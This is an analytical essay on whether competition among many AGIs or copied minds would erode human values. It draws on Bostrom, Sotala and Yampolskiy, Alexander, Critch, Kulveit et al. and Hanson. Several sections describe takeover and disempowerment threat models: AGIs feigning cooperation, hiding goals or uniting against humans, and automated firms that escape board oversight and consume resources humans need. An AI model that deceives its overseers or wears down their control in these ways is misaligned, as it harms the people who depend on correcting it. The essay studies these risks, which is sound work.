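# Would competition among many AGIs wear away human values?

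## The claim that competition among AGIs would wear away values

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Much of the early writing on its dangers concerned a single system that would improve itself faster than anyone could respond and then take control of the world. Some authors answered that the danger came from having only one AGI. They thought that if many existed and none could dictate to the rest, the AGIs would restrain one another, much as rival states do in a balance of power. Such a world is usually called multipolar. Its opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton need not be a machine, and Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, counts a world government as one possible form.

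A balance of power among AGIs might prevent a takeover and still end badly. AGIs competing for resources would grow at different speeds, and the fastest growers would tend to be those that put the fewest resources into anything except growth. Leisure, compassion, art and perhaps consciousness take time, energy or computing power. Over a long enough period, the agents that devote resources to these things could shrink to a negligible part of the world, even if no agent attacked another and most of them would have preferred a different outcome.

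### Many AGIs that police one another

The multipolar proposal is easiest to find in a survey by Kaj Sotala, a former researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013), published by MIRI, sorts the field's ideas into societal proposals, external constraints on what an AGI can do, and internal designs that would give an AGI safe motivations. A later version in the journal *Physica Scripta* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) keeps the same three groups.

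Several of the societal proposals would absorb AGIs into existing institutions. The economist Robin Hanson wanted a legal framework that both humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding. He thought people should care less about what AGIs want and more about whether AGIs obey the law well enough to respect human property. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, likewise wanted dealings between people and machines to rest on property and reciprocity. Neither proposal depends on any one AGI being benevolent.

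The idea of mutual policing appears among the external constraints, under the heading "AGI enforcement". Hall expected many kinds of AGI, with those built to be moral keeping the unsafe ones in check. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, two AGI developers, proposed a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence, so that if one began to misbehave the others could stop it. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, and they looked for a course between holding back development and rushing ahead. In their view, a community of AGIs might fail to stop one member's runaway self-improvement, but it would be more likely than humans to notice it in time.

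Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that such a community protects people only if most of its members already have values compatible with human ones. Mutual policing guards against the occasional AGI that goes wrong, but it does nothing if the usual way of building AGIs is flawed, since the members might then unite against humans. They add that even a network a hundred times more intelligent than a network of humans could meet a still more capable AGI that it could not stop. They conclude that AGI enforcement is a variant of the internal-design proposals and cannot work on its own.

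That conclusion may owe something to the survey's origins. When Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser presented an earlier draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, they said that they commented on the proposals from an "SI-ish" point of view. SI was the Singularity Institute, MIRI's former name, and its researchers had long held that safety must come from an AGI's own goals. The reply still looks sound to me, because a police force with bad aims is no protection, but it concerns how AGIs start out. Competition raises a different worry, about what happens later to a community that started out well.

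Sotala and Yampolskiy touch on that second worry in three places. In one, they note that one could argue a gradual arrival of AGI (a "soft takeoff") is more dangerous than a sudden one, because it leaves room for several competing AGIs, and those "least burdened" with goals such as respect for human values would prevail. Many writers think a gradual arrival is safer because it leaves time to correct mistakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the competition argument a single sentence, with no model and no estimate of how long the process would take.

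They return to the subject when discussing emulations, or uploads, which are software copies of particular human brains that think and work as the person would. The predictions they collect about which traits would spread include a willingness to be copied and an indifference to deletion so long as another copy survives. They do not consider all of these changes bad, and they allow that the evolutionary dynamics "might not be as bad as they seem at the moment".

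The claim appears a third time in their answer to Hall, who thought that competition would improve AGIs. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall argues that people have become better as they became smarter and that AIs will continue this trend. He looked for "evolutionary invariants", traits that would survive intense competition and also make an AGI treat people well. He lists self-interest, long planning horizons, knowledge, an understanding of evolutionary ethics, and guaranteed honesty. He includes self-interest because a community can reward or punish an agent only if the agent cares what happens to it.

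Sotala and Yampolskiy object that, in evolutionary terms, an agent does better by looking cooperative when useful and cheating when it can get away with it than by cooperating honestly. Reciprocity also works best between equals, so AGIs might deal fairly with one another and still jointly exploit humans. Their openness to inspection would last only while they needed others more than others needed them. The objection is stronger against Hall's hope for human welfare than against the possibility that AGIs would remain decent among themselves.

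### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection to a multipolar world runs as follows.

1. Agents differ in what they value and in how they act on it.
2. Agents pass these traits on to their copies and successors.
3. Some values are costly: pursuing them uses resources, or rules out strategies that would help an agent compete.
4. Agents that gain resources faster come to hold a larger share of the total.
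5. No law, agreement or ruler interrupts the process.
6. So agents with costly values dwindle, and those values dwindle with them.

Selection is the process by which types that copy themselves or gain resources faster become a larger share of a population. Fitness is how fast a type grows, in copies or resources, in a given environment. A fit type is not necessarily a good one, and it may be unfit in another environment.

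Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. Biology bears mainly on steps 1, 2 and 4, because natural selection acts on heritable variation and unequal growth. Economic models of workers that employers can copy bear on steps 2 and 4. Bostrom's scenarios and the philosophical analysis of good values bear on step 3. So do models of a race to settle space, where the question is whether a civilization that saves resources for later must expand more slowly. Experiments in which AI models compete test steps 3 and 4 on a very small scale. The conduct of AI companies is evidence on steps 3 and 5, because it shows whether rivals drop costly safeguards and whether anyone can hold them to a promise. Treaties and regulation bear only on step 5.

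Step 2 looks stronger for software than for animals because, as Bostrom notes, the offspring of an uploaded mind would be an exact copy that needs no time to grow up. But if copies never differ from their originals, new variation has to come from developers who build different systems or from agents that choose to alter themselves. In a population that guarded against both, selection would have little variation to act on.

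Step 3 covers two ways an agent's values can put it at a disadvantage. The agent may spend part of its income on something other than growth, or it may refuse a profitable move. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives extortion as an example of the second. A group that represents and values many human lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so better tools for blackmail would favour callous groups.

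### How fast a small difference adds up

Step 4 is close to plain arithmetic. Let C be the resources of careful agents, which honour some costly value, and R those of their rivals. If C grows at a constant rate c and R at a constant rate r, the odds between them after t periods are

R(t) / C(t) = [R(0) / C(0)] × e^((r − c) × t)

The odds depend on the two growth rates only through their difference. Suppose the careful agents start with 99% of all resources and their rivals grow one percentage point faster per period. That gap could arise innocently. If an agent that reinvests all its gains grows by 10% per period, one that sets aside a tenth of its gains for music or the care of animals grows by 9%.

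After 1,000 periods the exponent is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and e^10 is about 22,026. The starting odds of 1 to 99 become about 222 to 1 in the rivals' favour, leaving the careful agents with about 0.45%. The shift would be hard to notice early on, because the careful agents still have 97% after 100 periods. The two sides draw level around period 460. If the careful agents began at 99.9% instead of 99%, that would happen only about 230 periods later.

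The formula is not evidence that the gap in growth rates exists or will last. With no gap, the careful agents keep their 99% share indefinitely, and with a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point, their share takes about 46,000 periods to fall to 50%. The length of a period also matters. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less, so a thousand periods might be a short time. At the pace of human generations, a thousand periods would be longer than recorded history.

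Careful agents can lose share while the amount they hold grows. If they grow at 2% per period and their rivals at 3%, they end with 0.45% of the total but nearly 500 million times what they began with. Someone who cares about how much music or kindness the world contains might find that tolerable. The argument's conclusion is much bleaker when resources are limited, which is why it matters whether the agents are in a Malthusian condition, where population grows until average income is only enough to survive and reproduce.

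Bostrom explains how such a state could return. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for about two centuries because humans reproduce slowly and mostly do not want as many children as they could support. Software minds would be able to reproduce quickly, and selection could favour those that want to copy themselves. Even if a civilization spread in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Once the total stops growing, one type can expand only at another's expense, and an agent that spends on anything besides survival and copying falls behind others and also shrinks in absolute terms.

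### Which kind of competition is at issue

Human workers probably could not compete with AGIs in the long run. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observed that there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it became too low to pay for their feed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, AIs that bid against one another for human cooperation raise the share that humans receive, which is the kind of benefit people hope for from a multipolar world. But the value of that cooperation falls to zero once AIs stop depending on people, however many AIs there are.

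Losing jobs to machines would not by itself remove human values from the world, since machines could do all the work for human ends. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hanson's readers compare a humanity living on a small fraction of a much larger economy to retired people, who do no paid work but whose savings others still respect.

Whether they would do so depends on solving the alignment problem, the problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals their makers intend. The two survey authors reject mutual policing mainly because of this problem. They point out that no society has found a reliable way to instil chosen values even in its own children, and that an AGI might hide its real goals better than any human could. A world full of misaligned AGIs would be a disaster whether or not they competed.

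Now suppose that alignment succeeds, some AGIs faithfully serve good values and are as capable as any others, and nobody needs human labour. Would these AGIs still lose ground to equally capable agents with different values, because of what good values require? The six steps address this question, and the dispute centres on step 3. The agent that sets aside a tenth of its gains for music might instead postpone the music until the race is over, in which case it would grow as fast as anyone.

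### The main texts, 1994 to 2026

Hanson began the discussion in 1994 with "If Uploads Come First", an essay on an economy of copied minds, and in 1998 he modelled economic growth with machine intelligence. Bostrom reached a pessimistic conclusion in 2004, describing scenarios in which competition leaves nothing that people would value. Hall gave a hopeful answer in *Beyond AI* in 2007, and Goertzel and Pitt published their proposals in 2012. Sotala and Yampolskiy presented both sides together in 2013. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks restated the worry in terms of evolutionary biology.

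More recent work is divided. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the concern that competitive pressure will lead people to hand social functions to AI in ways that erode important values, but it also notes that peaceful competition has been a major source of human progress. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) looks for constitutional principles that would keep a population of interacting AI agents aligned as it evolves. These principles are written rules that humans give the agents at the outset. The paper's model is human groups, where people who punish cheats at their own expense can sustain altruism. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* is more pessimistic. In its illustrative example, selection among AI variants ends the mutually beneficial arrangement with humans sooner than it would end if the mix of variants stayed fixed.

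## Scenarios in which competition leaves nothing of value

The pessimistic view draws most on Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, circulated as a draft in 2001 and published in 2004. Bostrom wrote mainly about uploads and enhanced humans, but his argument depends little on where the competing minds come from. He asks whether evolution could keep producing ever more complex and intelligent beings and still eliminate everything we value. He sets aside sudden catastrophes, such as nuclear war, and futures in which life becomes simpler.

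### The Panglossian view

Bostrom uses "Panglossian" for the belief that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will keep leading in good directions because it has done so until now. The word comes from Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, who teaches that all is for the best. Evolution's record so far looks impressive, since unconscious replicators gave rise to animals with minds, language and reason, and over the last few centuries people have become healthier, richer and better informed.

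His first objection is that the record may reflect luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arises, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its origin. The survivors on the remaining planets would look back on an unbroken history of success, but they could not infer the odds from it. This objection is strong for the long climb from cells to intelligence. It is weaker for recent centuries, because people in 1500 could already wonder about their origins, and nothing guaranteed that their descendants would live longer than they did.

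The second objection also applies to the recent record, and the rest of his paper develops it. Even if progress was close to inevitable until now, its causes may stop operating. He argues for agnosticism about whether they will, writing that we have no strong reason for or against assuming that harmful evolutionary paths are the default.

This limited aim matters for judging his method, which is to describe possible futures in some detail. A scenario that is more than barely conceivable can undermine someone's certainty that things will go well. But it gives no probability, so a reader who already put the chance of a good outcome at 80% need not change that estimate. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) defends this sort of inquiry by arguing that predictability comes in degrees, and that ruling out even one scenario is a small success. He adds that the distant future is sometimes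 easier to foresee than the near future. We may not know where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but we can predict that she will have arrived after five. An argument from selection makes a similar claim, since it predicts where competition will lead but not how it will get there. The prediction is good only if the fastest-growing agents really are the ones without values that take resources to act on, and if they keep that advantage.

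### Minds that outsource themselves

In the first scenario, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate mental modules, such as one for arithmetic, and connect modules from different uploads. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and are more productive, which pushes the others to conform. Uploads then start to buy services they used to perform for themselves. One rents an arithmetic service to do its accounts, another hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually some hand their personal decisions to an executive module that reads their goals and manages their assets. Bostrom compares the uploads that still do everything themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and in time the outsourcers displace them.

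Nobody in this story attacks or deceives anyone, and each purchase makes sense to the upload that makes it. In the end there might be only single modules and vast colonies of modules, with no room for human-like minds. He thinks that whether this would be bad depends on what the new entities are like, and he compares them with things that exist today. We value corporations only for what they do for people, we delete computer code freely, and a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain harms nobody if the rest then works better. He does not object to replacing neurons with silicon, but he worries about an "uninhabited society", rich and technically brilliant, in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits.

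Bostrom's scenario rests on two assumptions, and he establishes neither. The first is that the most efficient package of mental modules would not resemble a whole human mind. He grants that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit a particular executive module, in which case the best package could be roughly a whole person. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies do some things in-house when they could buy every service on the market. He answered that buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. Bostrom cites this literature as background but does not apply it. If dealings between modules used enough resources, outsourcing would stop well short of the whole mind.

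The second assumption is that complexes very unlike human minds would not be conscious. He offers no theory of consciousness that would settle whether this is true. He says that most of us would value such complexes only if they could have experiences, and that we can imagine a society in which none of them do.

His other scenario, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", needs neither assumption. Here minds stay whole and conscious, but the valuable things they do become rare or disappear. He lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, friendship and parenting among the activities that people enjoy for their own sake. Humans enjoy them because doing so was adaptive in our evolutionary past. In a future economy, the fittest worker might be one who does dull, repetitive work without pause to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Such workers would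 have experiences, but the world would have lost most of what makes life worth living.

The plausibility of this scenario depends on whether joyless workers are the most productive. Among humans they usually are not, since exhausted and miserable people work badly. The scenario therefore assumes that selection or deliberate editing could remove the need for rest and pleasure without making the workers less capable.

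### Comfort as a passing disequilibrium

One objection to both scenarios is that nothing like them is happening. People in rich countries have more leisure than most of their ancestors had, although competition never stopped. Bostrom answers that they are comfortable because their desires have not yet adapted to their circumstances, which he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium.

His simplest example of how far human behaviour is from maximizing fitness in the modern environment is the sperm bank. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm as often as he could, and a woman would donate eggs. Hardly anyone does this, because people want sex, love and children to bring up, and few have a strong desire for reproductive success itself. Couples in developed countries also often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep alive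 any children beyond that number.

Some groups come closer. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and regards large families as a blessing, average nine children per woman. In a twin study he cites, Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. He also cites evidence that genes influence how many children people have. If technology and society stayed as they are now, he would expect humans to evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong instinctive dislike of contraception, unless a culture of large families spread first. Either way, population growth would catch up with economic growth, and the Malthusian condition would return.

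The figures show that fertility differs between groups, but the difference changes the population only if children keep their parents' attitudes. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander 2014), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes a case in which they may not. In Alexander's account, writers in the Quiverfull movement, Christians who believe that God wants them to have as many children as possible, expect to grow from 2% of the population to half of it within three generations if they have eight children per family while everyone else has two. The arithmetic is right, since fourfold growth in each of three generations turns 2 people into 128, against 98 others. But the writers admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. They expect to do better, but if they did not, eight children would yield only 1.6 new followers per couple, and the movement would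 shrink by a fifth in each generation.

This brake would not apply to software minds, because an exact copy inherits any wish to make more copies and has no childhood in which that wish could change. So the disequilibrium argument gives a weaker prediction about human societies than about populations of copied minds, and Bostrom's case depends on the latter.

### Play and art as signals

Bostrom notes that our Pleistocene ancestors already had many of our apparently useless pleasures, so a mismatch between old desires and new conditions cannot explain them all. He adds that other species make flamboyant displays too. Biologists often explain such displays as costly signals. A weak peacock could not survive with a huge tail, so peahens do well to treat the tail as a sign of strength. Dancing, joking and expensive parties may likewise show fitness, status or wealth that others could not observe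 directly.

Play, art or consciousness might survive even if they had no direct use in an economy of advanced minds, because they could signal some other strength. Bostrom finds this hard to rule out but gives three reasons for doubting it.

His first reason is that many of these displays evolved to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract. This applies to displays like the peacock's tail but not to contests for prestige. The passage on display that he quotes, from a paper by E. Kansa, includes continental road systems and the Moon landings among the prestige contests of modern states, and neither has much to do with attracting mates.

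The second reason is that advanced minds might find more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Banks already rely more on statements and certificates of ownership than on a borrower's suit or watch. In future, an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify that it has the claimed ability. The certificate would be as hard to fake as the display, and an honest agent would need far fewer resources to get it. This seems to me the best of the three reasons, because it shows how competition itself could remove the display. It also gives the optimists some support. If outsiders can inspect a mind, they can check whether it will keep a promise, and he suggests later in the paper that advanced agents might use mind-scanning to commit themselves verifiably and permanently to an alliance. So the technology that made art useless as a signal could also help enforce an agreement to protect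 art.

The third reason is that costly displays need not be worth having. The Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest destroyed large quantities of their own wealth in ceremonies where chiefs competed for standing, and people also send costly signals through fashion, gang violence and military bravado. He leaves open whether future displays would resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. So the survival of signalling would not be enough for optimism, but the reply does not show that the valuable kinds would vanish.

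### Two ways of losing

Bostrom separates two meanings of "outcompeted". In the usual biological case, one type gradually takes over another's resources until the other dies out. Alternatively, eudaemonic agents could live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but account for an ever smaller share of the population and its wealth.

He doubts that the second outcome would be stable, since the larger population might eventually seize what the smaller one has, but he counts it as a disaster even if it lasts. He compares the fitness-maximizers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used for something meaningful. Strict enforcement of property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already own, but it would not win back what others claimed first. The most important unclaimed resources are in space, where the faster colonizers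 would arrive before the eudaemonic agents.

This judgment compares the outcome with what eudaemonic agents could have had. Compared with the present, a shrinking share of a growing total can still be a gain. Bostrom partly accepts this view when he discusses policy, where he says the goal is to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. By that standard, non-sentient robots that own property could do good on balance even if they reduced the eudaemonic share, as long as they increased overall resources enough.

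A shrinking share is therefore a disaster only if eudaemonic agents could have used the resources had others not taken them. Unclaimed matter in distant galaxies seems to meet this condition, but wealth that exists only because the machines created it does not.

He also mentions in passing a third way to lose, in which eudaemonic agents might survive by giving up their inclinations or permanently suppressing them to keep up. No lineage would die out and no property would change hands, so counting survivors or measuring wealth would not reveal the loss.

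### Why a free market might not protect them

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could preserve their way of life just by spending their own money on it. An economist could ask why they would need any special protection. Governments do not usually see a need to tax investment so that people will consume more, because people can decide for themselves how much to save and how much to enjoy.

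The first is theft. Powerful agents of other types might seize property in a coup or a series of small assaults, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects resources to flow mostly from them to the other agents, which would be more productive.

However, he thinks a general war for resources would probably not set all eudaemonic agents on one side against their rivals on the other. Alliances would be mixed, and coalitions would bargain for the support of unaffiliated agents. If members could bind themselves permanently, eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side on good terms might be safe from then on. He still regards this as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach security, but less efficient agents would not necessarily lose, because they could make treaties, which plants and animals competing for a niche cannot do.

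His second reason is that values may drift. The eudaemonic type can last only if its members either live forever without changing their preferences or reproduce almost exclusively in ways that pass those preferences on undiluted. Error-correcting codes could make copying very reliable, but minds could still come to want different things as they learn, add new abilities or absorb ideas from others. He suggests that an upload could guard against this by appointing a copy of itself as an overseer with the power to reverse changes the original would have rejected.

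A small amount of drift could matter even if all agents grew at the same rate. Suppose that one eudaemonic agent in a thousand loses its values in each generation and that none ever regains them. After about 693 generations, half of the original eudaemonic population has lost its values. If agents without these values gain them at a tenth of that rate, the eudaemonic share settles at about 9%. If the two rates are equal, it settles at one half. Nobody knows the ratio between the rates, and Bostrom doesn't argue that losses would exceed gains, only that something would have to balance them.

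The third reason is free-riding. A million people might all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the far future. But if each sees that a personal contribution would make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, such minds will disappear, even though everyone would have been better off if all had paid into a conservation fund. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Markets supply too little of such goods.

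Free-riding threatens only what depends on deliberate sacrifice for a distant population. An agent that enjoys music can spend its own resources on music and has no reason to wait for others to do so. If eudaemonic agents live a very long time, keep their values and are safe from robbery, their ordinary spending on themselves preserves the type without using anyone else's resources. The third reason, free-riding, therefore applies only if the first or second already does.

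Bostrom also thinks that losses could begin before any selection takes place. A state that expected its eudaemonic policies to make it fall behind might cut them back at once. The dispute would then depend on what rivals expect of one another, as it does in the essay that popularized this worry.

### Traps that nobody wants

*Meditations on Moloch* appeared on Alexander's blog *Slate Star Codex* in July 2014. Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* made Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, a symbol of industrial civilization. Alexander uses the name for systems that persist even though everyone inside them hates them. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill any person who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. If all citizens expect the others to follow the rules, each obeys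 out of fear of the rest, and there is no dictator to overthrow.

Most of his cases are less contrived. They include sweatshops, arms races, and countries that lower taxes to attract each other's businesses. In each, one competitor gains an edge by giving up something valuable, and the others must copy the move or fall behind. Everyone ends up roughly where they started, but without the thing they gave up. This competition is negative-sum, unlike the process in the outsourcing story, where the winners get what they want. One of his examples combines the two. Rats on an island live well and make art until their numbers reach the limit of the food supply. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it starves.

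Alexander also asks why human life has not already sunk to that level, and his answer is probably the most useful part of the essay for judging the claim about AGIs. He finds four restraints. People currently have more resources than they need to survive. Bodies have physical limits, so even a slave-owner who cares only about output must let his workers eat and sleep. Firms and politicians usually have to satisfy customers, workers and voters to win. People can also coordinate through laws and social norms.

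He illustrates the third restraint with an Ethiopian coffee plantation. The owner cannot let the coffee become too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and cannot let conditions become too harsh, or Ethiopians will stop working there. But customers won't stop buying over a pesticide they don't know is harming them, and the owner has less need to keep workers content if there is a glut of them or a robot can pick the coffee. The market never protected a rare bird that nests on the land. He expects technology to weaken the first three restraints, since minds that copy themselves can use up any surplus and machines do not need sleep. That would leave coordination, which he thinks can hold only if a single power that shares human values ends up in charge.

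In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, Nintil thinks that niceness can win if we do little more than replace the essay's apparent assumption of 100% selfish behaviour with one of 95%. This is a good objection wherever a few unselfish people can change the incentives for the rest, for example by shunning cheats or running honest institutions. The objection is weaker for Alexander's sweatshop example. The factory owner and his competitors may all want to pay higher wages, but any owner who raises them alone loses customers to cheaper rivals. Better motives help there only if they lead the owners to a binding agreement.

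### The production web

Alexander took most of his examples from human history. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former MIRI research fellow, wrote scenarios about automated companies in a March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

In the first version, several firms sell software that analyses a company's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so the software spreads to almost every industry. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, because they can negotiate faster than firms run by people. Together with robotic manufacturers they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years most of their human workers have left with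 generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has suffered harm. Even the companies' board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web too heavily to stop it. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

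Critch then varies the details, but the ending stays the same. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the new firms and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and grow quickly, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A fast version takes months and starts with self-running organizations that trade in a digital currency. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce more, so making one company's AI safe would not be enough. He recommends reducing the pressure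 as well.

Every detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely, so an ending that holds across many changes of detail is more credible than one that depends on a particular sequence. Critch's variations make his ending more credible in this way, but they share their main premise, that the more automated firm always gains ground and the others have to follow. A later reviewer who admired the post doubted this premise, pointing out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may revolt. Critch's agreement with Alexander is not independent support either, since Critch lists *Meditations on Moloch* among the earlier work on his theme.

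A second objection, from other readers, was that the story describes an ordinary failure to align each AI. The firms' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that training has tuned for productive business, so the firms do not serve their owners even at the start. These readers asked why an automated company that did serve its shareholders would let them run out of oxygen. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A board might begin by meeting its automated chief executive regularly to correct its decisions, then cut back the meetings because they made the company slower than its rivals. Every other board would do the same while wishing that all of them would stop.

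This reply explains how competition could wear down oversight that started out good, which is closer to the claim about AGIs than the original story is. But cutting meetings leads to extinction only if the executive's remaining faults are serious, and a very reliable executive would need few meetings anyway.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this line of thought from companies to society as a whole. It argues that incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that society depends on, including the economy, culture and the state. Present trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance. As with the coffee plantation, institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and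 audiences, and they would need them less as AI took over those roles. Earlier work had mostly studied such effects one system at a time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is concerned with what humans can still influence, whereas Bostrom asks whether anyone is left who is conscious and enjoys life. Either loss could happen without the other. Humans might lose all influence to machines that go on caring for them and for art, or they might keep formal control of a society in which competition has eliminated leisure. The paper therefore supports the claim that competition would erode human values only if we also assume that systems outside human influence would not preserve those values on their own.

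*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in such scenarios. It argues that the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a related account by Kasirzadeh both assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power gradually. That combination is questionable, because rapid improvement might produce a system able to seize control outright long before the gradual process is complete, while a stall would give governments and voters time to notice what they are losing and respond. The gradual scenario therefore requires AI to keep improving at a pace between these two.

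This scenario has a practical advantage over stories about uploads because people could detect the process while it was under way. Years before the end, they could measure falling shares of income paid to people or growing numbers of decisions that no person can reverse. Kulveit and colleagues call for more data collection, international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

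## Economic models of workers that can be copied

Bostrom and Alexander both expect minds that copy themselves to use up any surplus they might have spent on things they care about. Hanson gives the fullest account of how this would happen. Anyone with spare hardware could copy a software worker that already knows the job, whereas an employer can train a person but cannot manufacture one.

### How copying lowers wages

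Suppose a software accountant earns $50 an hour, and the hardware and energy to run one more copy cost $1 an hour. Whoever makes that copy gains $49 for each hour it works. Other people make copies too, and the growing supply of accounting lowers the wage. Copying remains profitable until the wage is close to $1. Human accountants who do the same work can charge no more than the copies, so if $1 an hour doesn't cover food and rent, they have to live on something other than wages.

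In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said wages would cover two smaller items besides the cost of hardware: the cost of training a worker for the job, divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra pay is needed to get two productive emulations to compete for it. Because the copies share the training cost, skill would no longer earn much. For example, training that costs $1 million adds only $100 per copy if there are 10,000 copies. Since two rivals are enough for competition, a job could pay badly even if very few minds could do it.

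A growing economy also needs more labour, so the result depends on which grows faster. Let the number of copies double every week and output double every four weeks, which is far faster than any economy has ever grown. After twelve weeks:

- workers have multiplied by 2^12 = 4,096
- output has multiplied by 2^3 = 8
- output per worker is 8 / 4,096 = 1/512 of what it was

If workers receive a constant share of output, their pay falls by about 40% a week. The accountant's pay, which started at 50 times the cost of running a copy, would fall to that cost in under eight weeks. Copying would then slow to the rate at which the economy could pay for more hardware, so the population explosion would end, but wages would stay low.

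Even the light-speed expansion into space that Bostrom considers could not keep up with rapid population growth for long. In the thousandth year of expansion, the reachable volume of space would grow by about 0.3%, while a population would grow about 4.5 quadrillion-fold if it could keep doubling every week.

Bostrom also thinks that if uploads could copy themselves without limit, guaranteeing them an income would quickly bankrupt whoever paid it, however fast the economy grew. In the worked example, paying every copy would cost 0.1% of output at the start, 51% after twelve weeks, and more than total output by the end of week fourteen. The guarantee would also remove the financial check on copying, because copies that couldn't earn enough to support themselves would still have an income.

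Like Bostrom, Hanson expects fertile groups to bring back subsistence incomes eventually, even without copying. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Good News About Subsistence*, Hanson says such groups need only double once a century, because economic growth must eventually fall below that rate. Caplan agrees about biological humans, with caveats. Copying would shorten the process from centuries to weeks.

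### Who would agree to make copies

A person might refuse to make copies that would have to live on so little. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start without her possessions, her spouse or her job. She might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, even if it had to borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its wages.

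An uploaded lawyer willing to be copied would keep making copies until the expected wage fell to the lowest income she would accept for them. Other lawyers might find the idea repellent and refuse, but wages would still fall because a few willing uploads could fill every opening. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of working lawyers would be copies of one person.

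Hanson argues that wages could stop falling at either of two limits. They would reach a "values limit" if almost no capable upload thought copies worth making at the going wage. They would reach a "subsistence limit" if workers on any lower income became so much less productive that they could not earn even that income. He concedes that with today's typical values wages would stop falling early, since few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence. But he doesn't expect values to stay typical. If one upload in a thousand accepts low wages and doubles every week while the others make no copies, the uploads that accept low wages are a majority after ten weeks. Investors would speed this up by looking for candidates with extreme or pliable values, who would be the best credit risks.

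Hanson expects this selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments. Uploads too shy about copying would lose ground, and so would those that made copies just because they liked having many, since they would run down their wealth. He counts leisure as a possible investment, so rest that made a worker more productive would survive. "Frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute its share to long-term productivity, would disappear. He also expects uploads to stop minding the deletion of a recent copy and to treat it much like forgetting a party after drinking too much. The desire for children might be the hardest value to change, though children would be a poor investment when adults could be copied ready-made.

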